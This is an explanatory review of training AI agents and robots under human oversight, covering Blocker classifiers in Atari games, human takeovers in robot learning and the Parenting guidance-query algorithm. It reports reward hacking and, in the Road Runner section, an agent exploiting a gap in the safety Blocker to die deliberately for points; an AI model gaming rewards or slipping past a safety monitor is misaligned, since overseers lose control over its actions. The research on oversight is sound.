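# Learning from human oversight when overseers may not understand the hazards

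## What does it mean to learn from human oversight?

Learning from human oversight is a family of methods for training AI systems. A person watches what a system does or is about to do, and the system learns from that person's reactions, such as which actions they stop, how they answer its questions, and which recordings of its behaviour they prefer. Researchers use these methods mainly because nobody can write down in advance everything that counts as doing a task like housekeeping well, and because a system that has to discover the rules for itself may do serious damage first. Researchers call the person a supervisor, parent, mentor or evaluator, among other things. Here, "overseer" means any of these.

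### A robot that folds laundry

Most of what a robot would need to learn to fold laundry in somebody's home while a person watches already exists. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence trained a two-armed robot on demonstrations, on labels recording whether each attempt succeeded, and on corrections from an expert who watched some of the attempts and could take over by remote control. The finished system folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for over two hours without interruption. Another company, 1X, plans to train its humanoid robot NEO in customers' homes. According to The Robot Report, owners could book a remote operator to guide NEO through a chore it does not know, so that it learns while the work gets done. 1X's *NEO Home Robot Order Today* gives 2026 as the year of the first deliveries.

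The agent is the robot together with the software that controls it. The state is the situation it is in, such as where the shirt lies, how the arms are bent, and whether somebody's hand is on the table. The agent has only an observation of that state, which for the Physical Intelligence robot means pictures from three cameras and readings from its joints and grippers. An action is whatever the agent does next. It can be as fine as one of the fifty joint commands this robot executes each second, or as coarse as "pick up the shirt". The policy, written π(a|s), is the rule that gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and training consists of changing that rule.

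Changing it for the better requires some measure of better. In reinforcement learning that measure is the reward, a number attached to each step. Amin and colleagues used about the simplest reward imaginable:

- −1 for every step before the last
- 0 for the last step, if the attempt succeeded
- −C for the last step, if the attempt failed, where C is a large constant

The sum of the rewards over an attempt is the return. A shirt folded in 3,000 steps earns −3,000, one folded in 4,000 steps earns −4,000, and a failure after 3,000 steps earns −3,000 − C, so the numbers favour success first and speed second. Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy with the highest expected return. Two further quantities help in that search. The value of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect from there onwards if it keeps to a given policy. The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s), where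 Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a first and following the policy afterwards; a positive advantage means that the action beats what the policy would do on average. (The usual formal setting for all this is a Markov decision process. It adds a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state, and often a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.)

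Even these numbers depend on a person, who has to judge whether the shirt counts as folded. Amin and colleagues say one limit of their system is that it relies on people to label successes, intervene and reset the scene between attempts.

### Mistakes that nobody can afford once

An untrained agent does not know which actions lead to high returns. It finds out by exploring, which means trying actions, some of them more or less at random. Training then makes the actions that went well more probable. But the agent receives the reward for an action only after taking it. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) therefore conclude in *Trial without Error*, a study of human intervention on Atari games, that an agent will avoid a catastrophic action only if it has already tried that action or a similar one. This applies to agents that learn purely by trial and error, with no prior knowledge and no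 predictive model of their surroundings. Raising the penalty does not prevent the first occurrence, because the agent receives the penalty only after the harm is done.

Saunders and colleagues discuss several ways around this problem. The agent could make its fatal mistakes in a simulation, but simulating people accurately is infeasible for many tasks, and safety matters most in tasks that involve people. It could start by imitating a careful human, which is much safer than starting at random, but small deviations from the human's behaviour can still be dangerous, and later reinforcement learning can reintroduce dangerous behaviour. Or it could learn a model of the world from safe experience and infer what to avoid, as chemists know to avoid substances that no human has been exposed to.

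The argument depends heavily on the assumption of "no prior knowledge". The Physical Intelligence robot had already trained on tens of thousands of hours of recorded demonstrations before it practised anything. For an agent like that, the argument applies to whatever the demonstrations left out. Demonstrations of people folding shirts, for example, contain very few harmful actions. Danger is also only one reason to involve a person. *BEE (2026)*, a method for training robots on human corrections, starts from the cost of letting real machines explore freely.

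Most mistakes are not catastrophic. Saunders and colleagues call an action catastrophic if the overseer deems it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training, and distinguish this from an action that is merely suboptimal. For a car that is learning to drive, hitting a pedestrian is catastrophic, while driving too slowly is only suboptimal. Folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down, a fault that Amin and colleagues removed with two rounds of practice, is also suboptimal, and a hundred bad folds are acceptable if the next thousand are good. Averages are the right measure for such progress. On all but one of their tasks, the robot ended up succeeding more than 90% of the time, which is practical for laundry but would be unacceptable if the failures included crushing someone's hand.

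This definition lets the overseer decide what counts as catastrophic. Saunders and colleagues chose this deliberately, because accidents in complex settings are too diverse for anyone to program a detector by hand. Taken literally, however, the definition excludes any disaster that the overseer fails to recognise. Two other definitions avoid this problem because they do not depend on what the overseer notices. A hazard is an action or state that leads to harm the overseer would reject if they understood it. A catastrophe is an outcome that is unacceptable even once.

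Four more terms describe how a learning agent comes to do harm. *PARENTING* (Frye and Feige, 2019) sets out to address three of them. Unsafe exploration is taking dangerous actions during trial-and-error search. Reward hacking is exploiting a flaw in the specified reward, as when a robot rewarded for an empty laundry basket stuffs the clothes under the bed. Negative side effects are undesirable outcomes that the agent causes on the way to its goal because the reward leaves them out, as when the robot knocks over a vase while taking the quickest route to the dryer. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it now meets.

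### What the overseer can do, and when

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 141 papers and sorted the feedback people give in training along nine dimensions, including whether it evaluates or instructs and whether it concerns behaviour the person has observed or only imagined. Where a single mistake can be fatal, the first thing to ask is whether the person's input comes before or after the action, which is not one of the nine dimensions.

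| Form of input | What the overseer does | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Stops an action the agent is about to take, usually substituting a safe one | Before the action |
| Guidance on request | Chooses among candidate actions, or rejects them all, when the agent pauses to ask | Before the action |
| Demonstration | Performs the task for the agent to imitate | Usually before the agent's own attempts |
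| Rating | Scores a piece of behaviour or marks it as a success or failure | After the action |
| Preference comparison | Judges which of two recordings or answers is better | Usually after the action |

Only blocking and guidance can prevent a particular harmful action. Ratings and comparisons can make the agent less likely to repeat it, so they suit cases where one bad attempt is tolerable or happens in simulation. Frye and Feige combine both kinds of oversight in Parenting, an algorithm in which the agent asks the person before acting in unfamiliar surroundings and otherwise records clips of its behaviour for the person to compare later. The person can therefore express a preference between options either before or after the agent acts.

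As *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types (2025)* defines them, demonstrations do not respond to anything the agent has done, whereas a correction improves an imperfect piece of the agent's behaviour. A demonstration can therefore be given long before a danger arises and still fail to address it. For example, someone who folds laundry competently never shows the robot what to do when a sleeve gets caught in its gripper.

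Taking over the controls, as the expert did with the Physical Intelligence robot, falls between the table's categories because it usually happens after something has started to go wrong but before the worst of it.

Metz and colleagues distinguish feedback that a person volunteers from feedback that the system requests. This matters because when the person can speak up at any time, a learning system may take silence as agreement. That inference is reasonable if the overseer was watching and understood what was happening, but not if they hadn't noticed anything.

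### The known-hazards assumption

In Frye and Feige's experiments, a program that calculates the right answer stands in for the parent, so the feedback is perfect. They limit their method to "environments where humans understand the existing dangers", but they consider that scope broad because people safely raise children to perform most of the tasks in our societies. The comparison is encouraging for familiar dangers such as stoves and staircases, but less informative about dangers that the machine introduces. A robot that handles heat, chemicals and heavy objects faster than any child may create dangers that no parent has had to learn about.

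We call this premise the known-hazards assumption. It holds when the overseer can recognise every relevant hazard in time to act on it. This requires the overseer to see the relevant facts, recognise the danger in them, foresee delayed effects and be able to act in time. Each of these requirements can fail separately.

What an overseer can see depends partly on where they are. Someone in the doorway cannot see what the far gripper is closing on, and a remote operator sees only what the cameras show. According to The Robot Report, NEO can blur the faces of people it interacts with to protect their privacy. If the blurring applies to the operator's view, the operator also cannot see someone wince and know to stop.

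An overseer needs relevant knowledge as well as a clear view to recognise a danger. For example, an overseer may watch the robot pour bleach into a bucket that already holds an ammonia-based cleaner, with both labels in full view, and not know that the mixture gives off toxic gas.

Delayed effects are harder because nothing may look alarming when the decision is made. If a robot never empties the dryer's lint filter, nothing it does on any single day would make a person intervene, and the fire starts months later. Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe "locally avoidable" if changing course just beforehand would avert it. They restricted their experiments to such catastrophes, so their overseers only had to spot an imminent one and supply an action that averted it, which took no skill at the game. They write that preventing catastrophes caused by an error hundreds of frames earlier requires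 much more understanding of the environment.

Human overseers may also be too slow. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person needs at least a tenth of a second to process one observation. At fifty commands a second, the laundry robot executes five in that time. An overseer who must approve each action therefore cannot supervise inherently fast tasks, and slowing everything down may make learning impractically slow. Frye and Feige suggest asking the person to judge higher-level choices instead of raw motor commands, perhaps by showing a video forecast of each candidate action. This gives the overseer more time, but they still need the relevant facts, so the forecast has to show the danger.

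The problems roboticists have noticed in human input are mostly clumsiness and inconsistency. Amin and colleagues train their robot to treat every human correction as a good action. They call this reasonable on the assumption that experts always correct well, but concede that even experts cannot guarantee consistent quality. *ROVE (2026)* reports that interventions on humanoid robots are often clumsy because the robots are so hard to steer, and that methods which treat these interventions as expert behaviour can learn the hesitations and errors. *BEE* predicts how consistently a human would correct each dimension of a movement and holds the policy close to the human only where the corrections agree. Remedies for clumsy or inconsistent corrections help much less when the humans lack knowledge, because people who share a misconception will correct the robot very consistently, and a filter for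 consistency would then hold the policy to the misconception.

### Why a stop button is not enough

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer needs more than the power to halt a system at any moment. They count oversight as effective if it reduces risk, and they name four conditions for it. Two concern the person's self-control and intentions. The other two are causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects, and epistemic access, sufficient knowledge of the situation in which the person has to decide.

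An overseer whose stop button does not work lacks causal power and has only the appearance of influence, which Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. The overseer in the bleach example has a working button but sees no reason to press it. Three of the four requirements in the known-hazards assumption (seeing, recognising and foreseeing) concern epistemic access, which a better button cannot provide. The fourth, acting in time, depends on both epistemic access and causal power. An overseer with a few seconds' warning may not have time to understand what is happening, and one with a split second may not have time to press the button.

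Epistemic access also includes knowing what to do instead. Stopping is often safe, but if a robot is pressing a hot iron onto a shirt, freezing it in place can start a fire. In the scheme of Saunders and colleagues, the overseer therefore replaces a dangerous action with a safe one. This requires the overseer to know which action is safe.

Sterz and colleagues allow an overseer to be unsure or even ignorant about parts of the situation, as long as the overseer knows enough to achieve their objectives. How much is enough depends on the job. The standard is easy to meet for collars and coffee spills, but if the objective is that no catastrophe happens even once, the overseer must know nearly every hazard that the agent can reach.

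## How does an agent learn from a person who blocks dangerous actions?

The most direct way to use an overseer's knowledge is to let them approve or block each of the agent's actions before it takes effect. Saunders and colleagues built such a scheme in 2017, called human intervention reinforcement learning (HIRL). A game-playing agent at that time could need 100 million steps of practice, far too many for a person to watch. In HIRL, a person therefore reviews actions for only a few hours, and a classifier trained to copy their decisions then does the blocking for as long as the agent runs.

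### From the person to the Blocker

At every step, the agent proposes an action a in state s, and the overseer looks at both. If the action is acceptable, it goes ahead and the agent receives the ordinary reward. If it would be catastrophic, the overseer replaces it with a safe action a* and gives the agent a penalty r* instead of the reward. In Pong, for instance, the researchers declared the bottom of the screen off limits. If the paddle is just above that zone and the agent proposes "down", the overseer sends "up" instead and the agent receives a large negative reward.

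The substitution prevents the harm this time, and the penalty makes the agent less likely to propose the same action again. The agent can therefore learn to avoid a catastrophic action without carrying it out.

Meanwhile, the software records every state and proposed action, along with whether the overseer blocked the action. These records are used to train the Blocker, the classifier that will take over from the overseer. The Blocker receives the game screen and the proposed action and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The more the case resembles those the overseer blocked, the higher the number.

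Someone then has to choose the threshold score above which the Blocker stops an action. If the Blocker stops a harmless action, the agent loses a little performance, but if it misses a dangerous one, the catastrophe happens. Saunders and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a very low threshold, at which the Blocker stops anything remotely suspicious, and raising it gradually until the agent can learn the game. A low threshold helps stop dangerous actions that get middling scores, but not those that score close to zero. A classifier can easily give a dangerous action such a low score when the picture is unlike any in its training data.

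Once the Blocker performs well on labelled examples it was not trained on, it takes over from the overseer and screens every action.

The Blocker also has to supply a safe alternative. In a fuller version of HIRL it would learn this from the overseer's substitutions, but Saunders and colleagues used simpler rules. In Pong the substitute was always "up". In Space Invaders the Blocker removed the shot and left the movement. In Road Runner the agent had to choose again and received a penalty for each rejected choice. The Blocker always let through the action with the lowest danger score, even if every action was fatal, because otherwise the agent might have had no action left to take.

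This procedure does not depend on how the agent works internally, so researchers who want to try a different learning algorithm can reuse the existing Blocker and skip the human phase.

### Three Atari games

Two of the researchers acted as overseers. For the first 4.5 hours of each experiment, a person watched every frame of the game, which ran slowly enough for them to react. After the Blocker was trained, the game ran at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours. The agents learned from scratch. The neural networks were tiny by current standards, and the Blocker for Pong had two image-processing layers with four filters each.

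Losing a game of Pong harms nobody, so the researchers simply stipulated what would count as a catastrophe.

| Game | Stipulated catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The agent's paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | About 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 without oversight |

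Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game, so the zero counts with oversight are a real achievement. Oversight also did not visibly reduce performance. Frequent blocking changes how a game responds to the agent's choices, which could have made the games harder to learn, but Saunders and colleagues saw no such effect.

In Road Runner, the Blocker cut deaths fiftyfold to 0.0001 per frame, which is still about a hundred deaths per million frames.

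Saunders and colleagues attached the Pong Blocker to agents with different network designs, to an agent that used a different learning algorithm, and to one that they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. It stopped every catastrophe in each case. Pong is a very favourable test, though, because the danger depends on a single visible fact, the height of the paddle.

In Space Invaders, the agent starts each game on the left of the screen. Once the overseer had blocked it from shooting the left-hand barrier a few times, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it received no penalties. It therefore rarely went under the other two barriers, so the overseer had little chance to block it there. Saunders and colleagues estimated that collecting enough examples would have taken 70 hours, so they started some games with the agent in the centre or on the right.

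That fix was sensible, but it depended on knowing where the two other barriers were. In a less familiar environment, the same thing could happen without anyone noticing. Blocking keeps the agent away from the danger the overseer already recognises, which may also keep it away from places where other dangers would have been discovered. The Blocker's training data would then contain no examples of those dangers. Its score on the held-back examples would still look good, because they come from the same games.

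### Why penalties alone did not work

Blocking dangerous actions for the agent's whole life is cumbersome. Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a large enough penalty could eventually replace the blocking. Their comparison agent went through the same human phase, but afterwards it received the penalty for each catastrophe and nothing blocked the action. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty exceeded everything the agent could earn in a whole episode, so causing a catastrophe could never be worthwhile. The agent learned to avoid catastrophes most of the time, but the rate did not appear to be heading for zero in any of the three games.

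In Pong, the researchers traced the problem to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. Once an agent has learned to stay out of the forbidden zone, it no longer receives penalties for entering it. The agent keeps training on other things, such as how to return the ball, and each update changes connections that the old lesson also depended on. Eventually the agent becomes likely to choose "down" near the bottom of the screen again. It enters the zone, receives the penalty and relearns the lesson, and then the cycle repeats.

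Another possible explanation is that the agent sometimes entered the zone by chance, because it chose its actions at random according to the probabilities in its policy. To separate the two explanations, Saunders and colleagues measured how many catastrophes per episode an agent with a Blocker attempted. They turned off learning by setting the learning rate to zero, and turned off randomness by making the agent always take its most probable action.

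| | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice according to the policy | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

The rate was higher when the randomness was removed but learning continued. Stopping the learning lowered the rate in both rows, to zero when the agent also had no randomness. Long after the agent had mastered the game, the probability that its policy gave to a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and 0.3.

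This is strong evidence for forgetting, although it comes from one simple game and one learning algorithm. An agent that behaves well now may stop doing so if it is still learning. Developers can keep a Blocker in place, stop training and use the agent as it is, or keep examples of old dangers in its training data. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, take the last approach, storing safe and unsafe experiences separately so that the unsafe ones don't vanish from the training data when they become rare.

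### A way of dying that the Blocker did not recognise

In Road Runner, unlike in Pong, the agent can raise its score through a catastrophe, which here means dying on Level 1. If it dies at precisely the right moment, it repeats part of the level and earns more points there than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. Other researchers had already seen agents discover this trick. A reliable Blocker would have ruled it out by preventing every death on Level 1.

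The first version seemed to work. Deaths were rare early in training, apart from a few spikes. Then, after 16 million frames, the death rate climbed until it was almost as high as with no oversight. Videos showed the agent running along the very top of the screen to the top right corner, where it waited for the Coyote to kill it. Saunders and colleagues presume that the Blocker missed this because the position looked so different from the deaths in its training data. The agent didn't need to understand the Blocker to find this gap. It tried many things at random. Most ways of dying brought only a penalty, but one brought points, so training made that one more common.

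The overseers knew that dying on Level 1 was forbidden, and anybody watching would have stopped the agent on its way to that corner. The known-hazards assumption held for the overseers but not for the classifier that had replaced them. A Blocker covers only the situations in which the overseer happened to make decisions, which is less than the overseer knows. Each new habit the agent develops is a distribution shift that can take it outside those situations. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back for further periods of oversight as the agent's behaviour changes, but they did not do this in these experiments.

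The researchers looked for labeling mistakes in the 20,000 frames of training data by reviewing episodes by hand and picking out frames on which the Blocker disagreed with the human label. After 20 minutes of corrections, they retrained the Blocker, and the average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

Twenty minutes is little work for such an improvement, and anyone who trains a classifier on human decisions should probably do the same. But this check only removes slips, which the researchers could recognise as soon as they looked at the frame again. It does not correct labels that are wrong because the overseer did not know of the danger.

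### How many hours of watching does a Blocker need?

Saunders and colleagues give a simple formula for the human time that HIRL takes:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the average time a person needs to process one observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs for its training, and ρ is the number of observations the person has to go through for each catastrophic one. For Pong the values were 0.8 seconds, 120 examples and 166 observations per example:

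0.8 s × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 s ≈ 4.4 hours

That is an afternoon's work, and it was so cheap because a beginner at Pong blunders towards the forbidden zone all the time. After about 200,000 frames the agent had learned to keep away, and ρ rose to around 100,000. Had the researchers started with an agent that already behaved this well, the sum would have been:

0.8 s × 100,000 × 120 = 9,600,000 s ≈ 110 days

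These are 24-hour days, so a person who watched for eight hours a day would need about 330 days just to teach a classifier that a paddle should not go near the bottom of the screen. Even at the human limit of a tenth of a second per observation, labelling would take two weeks without a break, so faster labelling would not make the scheme practical.

The formula implies that the better an agent already behaves, the longer the overseer has to wait for the examples that the Blocker needs. The agents that people most want to put to work have usually had a lot of prior training, so they need long periods of oversight. Oversight takes even longer when the dangers lie far from the starting point. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent of that period might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from, and Saunders and colleagues estimated that overseeing this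 would take a year or more. They concluded that their version of HIRL would not scale even to other Atari games.

A Blocker built today could start from a network that has already learned to interpret images, so it would probably need fewer than 120 examples. That would reduce N but not ρ. With ρ at 100,000, a person would still have to watch for about 22 hours to collect each example.

Most of the remedies that Saunders and colleagues proposed are therefore meant to reduce ρ. One is to have the agent seek out catastrophes early, while a person is there to block them, or to let it practise finding them in a simulation. Another is to call the person only when the agent comes near danger or reaches unfamiliar territory, an approach that guidance queries extend. The alarm that calls the person must then never miss a new danger, which is nearly as hard to achieve as a perfect Blocker. The formula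 also covers only the labels needed for training, and proving that a Blocker almost never fails takes many more.

### When the fatal mistake comes earlier

All the catastrophes in these experiments were locally avoidable, meaning the agent could avert them by changing course at the last moment. But if a car enters a bend too fast, steering can no longer prevent the crash by the time it is obvious, so a Blocker that judges one action at a time steps in too late.

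Xu and colleagues extended HIRL to cases like this. Their agent learns a model of how its surroundings respond to its actions. Before each action, the system uses the model to simulate the agent's current policy for several steps, and a group of Blockers rates the danger of each predicted state. If the danger of any predicted state exceeds the threshold, a planning program takes over. It compares many possible sequences of actions in the model, picks one that makes progress while staying away from danger, and carries out only the first step.

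One test task came in two versions that isolate the problem. In both, the agent has to steer a puck to a target without touching a barrier, but only one version lets the puck accelerate hard enough to swerve at the last moment. Xu and colleagues report that, over five simulated tasks, their method had fewer catastrophes and learned faster than the methods they compared it with, which included a version of HIRL.

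This makes the overseer's job easier, because they only have to label dangerous states and the model predicts which earlier actions would lead to them. An overseer who can recognise a crash doesn't need to notice beforehand that the car is going too fast. But someone still has to recognise the bad state when it occurs, and the model has to predict accurately far enough ahead to foresee the harm. That is feasible for a puck heading towards a barrier, but looking a few steps ahead doesn't help with a fire that starts months after a robot stopped cleaning the lint filter.

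### From blocking to taking over

On real robots, people now mostly intervene by taking over the controls. The operator watches the robot practise, keeping one hand on a joystick or a SpaceMouse, a knob that can be pushed and twisted in every direction. When an attempt starts to go wrong, the operator steers the robot out of trouble and then hands back control. This suits robots that act many times a second, because nobody has to approve each command.

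The simplest way to learn from a takeover is to imitate it. A robot trained only to copy demonstrations makes small errors that lead it into situations the demonstrations never covered, where it makes larger ones. In theory, its total loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Corrections show the robot what to do in the situations its own errors produce, so the loss grows only in proportion to the length. HG-DAgger, the standard method of this kind, trains the robot to reproduce what the operator did during takeovers. However, a robot trained this way also copies any clumsiness and will not become better than the operator.

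*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) is based on the observation that noticing a mistake is easier than correcting it well. Its example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that imitated the driver would learn to brake violently, when it should learn not to get so close. The method therefore bases the reward on when the person takes over, giving −1 to the step just before a takeover and 0 to every other step. Nobody has to write a reward for the task, and the robot learns to avoid behavior that makes the operator step in.

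Whether this works depends on how well the operator chooses when to intervene. Luo and colleagues tested this in simulation, with programs in place of human operators. In one test, the program scored only about 20 when it tried to make a two-legged figure walk, on a scale where a very good controller scores 100. The agent trained with this program's help scored 103 when the program intervened because a separate, better-informed estimate indicated that the figure was doing badly, but only 19 when it intervened at random moments. HG-DAgger scored 12. As the researchers made the estimate less accurate, the resulting policies got worse.

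They back this up with a bound on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best possible one:

V* − V ≤ min(V* − V_judge, V* − V_act) + δε/(1 − γ)

V* is the expected return of the best possible policy and V is that of the trained policy, both measured by the true reward, which the robot never observes. V_act is the return the operator would get by doing the task personally. V_judge is the return of the policy the operator has in mind when deciding whether the robot is doing well. In the last term, δ is how much worse an action must be than the operator's own choice before they step in, ε is how often the trained policy departs from the two reference policies, and γ is the discount factor. The corresponding bound for imitation from the same interventions replaces the minimum with V* − V_act.

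Suppose the best possible return is 100, and an operator would score 20 at the controls but judges by a standard worth 95. Leaving out the slack, imitation could fall 80 points short, while learning from the timing of takeovers could fall at most 5 points short. Learning from takeovers has this advantage only when people judge better than they act, as a good football coach does. Someone who has never heard of a hazard would neither avoid it at the controls nor object when the robot ran into it, so both gaps are large and the bound guarantees very little.

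With a human operator and a real robot arm, the method learned to fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 millimetres of tolerance. It reached a 100% success rate after 20 minutes, including all pauses. It reached 95% on a second task, unfolding a cloth.

### Robots that practise between takeovers

A year later Jianlan Luo, who also co-led that study, and other colleagues combined takeovers with an ordinary reward for finishing the task. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, call the system HIL-SERL, and it has become a common point of comparison for later work. Training runs as follows:

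1. The operator steers the robot through the task to collect about 200 images that show success and 1,000 that do not. A classifier trained on these supplies the reward, which is positive when the task is complete and zero otherwise.
2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a store called the demonstration buffer.
3. The robot practises on its own, and its experience goes into a second store.
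4. When the operator takes over, the steps under their control go into both stores.
5. Each round of training draws half of its data from each store.

The last two steps give the corrections their influence. The demonstration buffer stays small while the robot's own experience piles up, so on average a step in the buffer is used for training much more often than a step from the robot's own experience. The robot can still depart from what the operator did, because it learns from the reward which actions led to success.

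The tasks included plugging memory into a motherboard, assembling an IKEA shelf and fitting a timing belt with two arms. HIL-SERL succeeded in every test trial, which for nearly all tasks meant 100 out of 100. Imitation methods with a comparable amount of human input averaged 49.7%. Most tasks took between one and two and a half hours of training, and the timing belt took six. The robots were also faster than the ones that only imitated, at 5.4 seconds per attempt against 9.6. (A hundred successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of two or three per cent, which would matter if the failures were dangerous.)

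The corrections mattered a great deal for some tasks. When Luo and colleagues replaced them with 200 demonstrations, success fell to 48% at inserting the memory and to zero at mounting a car dashboard. The robot could flip an object in a pan with 100% success without corrections. In the runs they plotted, the human controlled a smaller share of steps as training went on, and eventually none.

Mobile robots can learn from takeovers even faster, and without any reward for the task. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) trained a wheeled delivery robot and a four-legged robot. Each training run took no more than 15 minutes, including about seven minutes of human supervision. Whenever the person takes over, the method assigns a value of +1 to the person's action and −1 to the action the robot was about to take. Further training spreads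 these values to steps where the person didn't intervene. The robot also learns to imitate the person directly.

In a corridor with obstacles and people, the resulting policy got past a moving person in 90% of 20 trials and made an emergency stop in all 20. A policy trained only to imitate a similar amount of demonstration succeeded 45% and 60% of the time, respectively. This is impressive for seven minutes of a person's time, but the robot still got stuck or collided in two of the 20 encounters with a moving person. Peng and colleagues state that they assume the person's actions are optimal and that any action the person lets pass is compatible with what people want.

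### Replacing most of the takeovers

The amount of human time required is again a problem in this newer work. HIL-SERL needs a skilled operator to watch the training continuously, and several groups have tried to automate the operator's part. The most recent attempt, *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), switches between the policy in training and two helper controllers. One helper steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration. The other, called CodePolicy, assembles a plan from ready-made movements, such as opening the gripper, based on where the objects seem to be. A scheduler learns during training when to use each controller, and it receives a small penalty each time it uses a helper. The system also periodically makes the policy act without help for a stretch, to measure how good it has become.

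Lin and colleagues compared this with HIL-SERL and two other automated systems from 2026, on five tasks that ranged from plugging in a USB connector to folding a towel.

| System | Average success after training | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

The difference in success is modest, with 269 successful trials out of 300 against 251 for the runners-up. HIL-SERL also did less well here than in its original study, where it reached 100% success on other tasks. The reduction in human control is much larger, and training took only 29 to 131 minutes per task.

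A person or one of the helpers still controlled the robot for 56% of the training steps on average, about as much as the human share under HIL-SERL. When Lin and colleagues removed CodePolicy, success on the two tasks they checked fell to zero. Much of the guidance has evidently moved from live corrections into a controller that contains knowledge of the task from the start.

Other groups still rely on live corrections. In *ReF-HIL* (2026), for example, training begins with 20 demonstrations and continues with corrections from an operator using a SpaceMouse. According to *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026), researchers now also use human takeovers to refine vision-language-action models, which are large pretrained networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The laundry robot from Physical Intelligence uses a model of this type.

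### What the operator still has to notice

None of these robot systems keeps a Blocker after training, when the policy runs by itself. Freezing the policy at that point prevents it from forgetting what it learned, but leaves nothing to check its actions in situations that training did not cover. Luo and colleagues note that they did not test HIL-SERL in unstructured environments, which include homes.

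During training, the operator's main job is to predict whether the robot will recover by itself. The HIL-SERL study advises operators to step in when the robot is heading for a state it cannot get out of or is stuck in a bad habit, and otherwise to let it explore. It also advises against repeatedly using long takeovers to complete the task, because the robot then overestimates how well things are going. Following this advice takes a good sense of the task and of the robot. An operator can develop that sense in an afternoon for a robot that plugs in memory cards, because a failed attempt is obvious and the next one can start within seconds.

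On some tasks, a person can't step in. In HIL-SERL, a robot learned to knock a single block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. The researchers considered the movement too fast for live corrections to be practical, so they used 30 demonstrations instead. This was acceptable because a fallen tower does no harm. On the other tasks, a low-level controller provided much of the protection during practice by keeping contact with objects gentle. The controller works without anyone's attention, but it only protects against dangers that show up as force, so it would not stop a robot from gently pouring the wrong chemical into a bucket.

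The measures of success have also changed. Saunders and colleagues counted catastrophes. *ReF-HIL* reports success, human intervention and efficiency, and UniIntervene++ reports success and the share of steps under human control. A falling intervention rate is a good sign if the operator would have noticed every problem, but otherwise the rate could fall because the robot's remaining faults are the ones the operator cannot see.

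The 0.8% figure for UniIntervene++ counts only the steps during which a person was steering, not the time they spent watching. The two helpers handle task failures, such as a gripper closing on nothing, but a person still has to override the policy in unsafe states. Lin and colleagues say operators used this override mostly in the early stages, when the policy was immature. It works only if someone is watching during the other 99.2% of the steps and can recognize an unsafe state.

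## Can an agent follow a person's judgement and still come to outperform them?

Blocking and takeovers work only while somebody is watching. An agent can instead act alone most of the time and stop to ask when it reaches something new. Frye and Feige built their 2019 algorithm, Parenting, around such questions. They also wanted the agent to become better at its task than the person answering them, which is hard if the agent only ever does what that person approves of. In RLIF, Luo and colleagues trained agents to outperform their operators by using the moment of a takeover as the training signal. Parenting instead shows the person longer and longer recordings of the agent's behaviour to reach the same goal.

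The algorithm's name comes from a loose analogy with raising a child. A parent says no to a toddler who reaches for something dangerous, and talks to an older child about its behaviour afterwards. Guidance queries, which come before an action, correspond to saying no, and comparisons of recorded clips, which come after it, correspond to the later talks. Direct policy learning, which trains the agent's choices on the overseer's answers, corresponds to obedience. Maturation, the gradual lengthening of the clips, corresponds to growing up.

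### Asking before acting

Frye and Feige tested the algorithm in gridworlds, small maps on which an agent moves one cell at a time. Leike, Martic and colleagues designed these maps in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) so that each isolates one safety problem. They found that two deep reinforcement learning agents of the time could not solve them satisfactorily. On one map, the agent has to cross an island to a goal without stepping into the water, which kills it.

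Before each step, the agent looks at the four cells around it and counts how often it has already asked for guidance in those surroundings. If this count, the familiarity, is f, the agent asks again with probability

P(ask) = p^f

where p is a number between 0 and 1 that the researchers choose. In completely new surroundings f is 0, so the agent always asks. How soon it stops asking depends on p. Frye and Feige used two values, which they called lax and conservative.

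| Earlier questions in such surroundings | Lax (p = 0.5) | Conservative (p = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 99% |
| 5 | 3% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 50 | practically 0% | 61% |

Suppose the agent reaches a corner of the island for the first time, with water below it and to its left. A guidance query then goes as follows:

1. The agent draws two different actions at random, according to the probabilities in its policy. Say they are "down" and "right".
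2. The overseer looks at both and picks "right".
3. The agent steps right and stores the question together with the answer.

If the agent had drawn "down" and "left", the overseer would have answered "neither" because both actions would have been fatal, and the agent would have had to draw again. If it had drawn "up" and "right" and they were equally good, the overseer would have answered "either", and the agent would have stored a tie.

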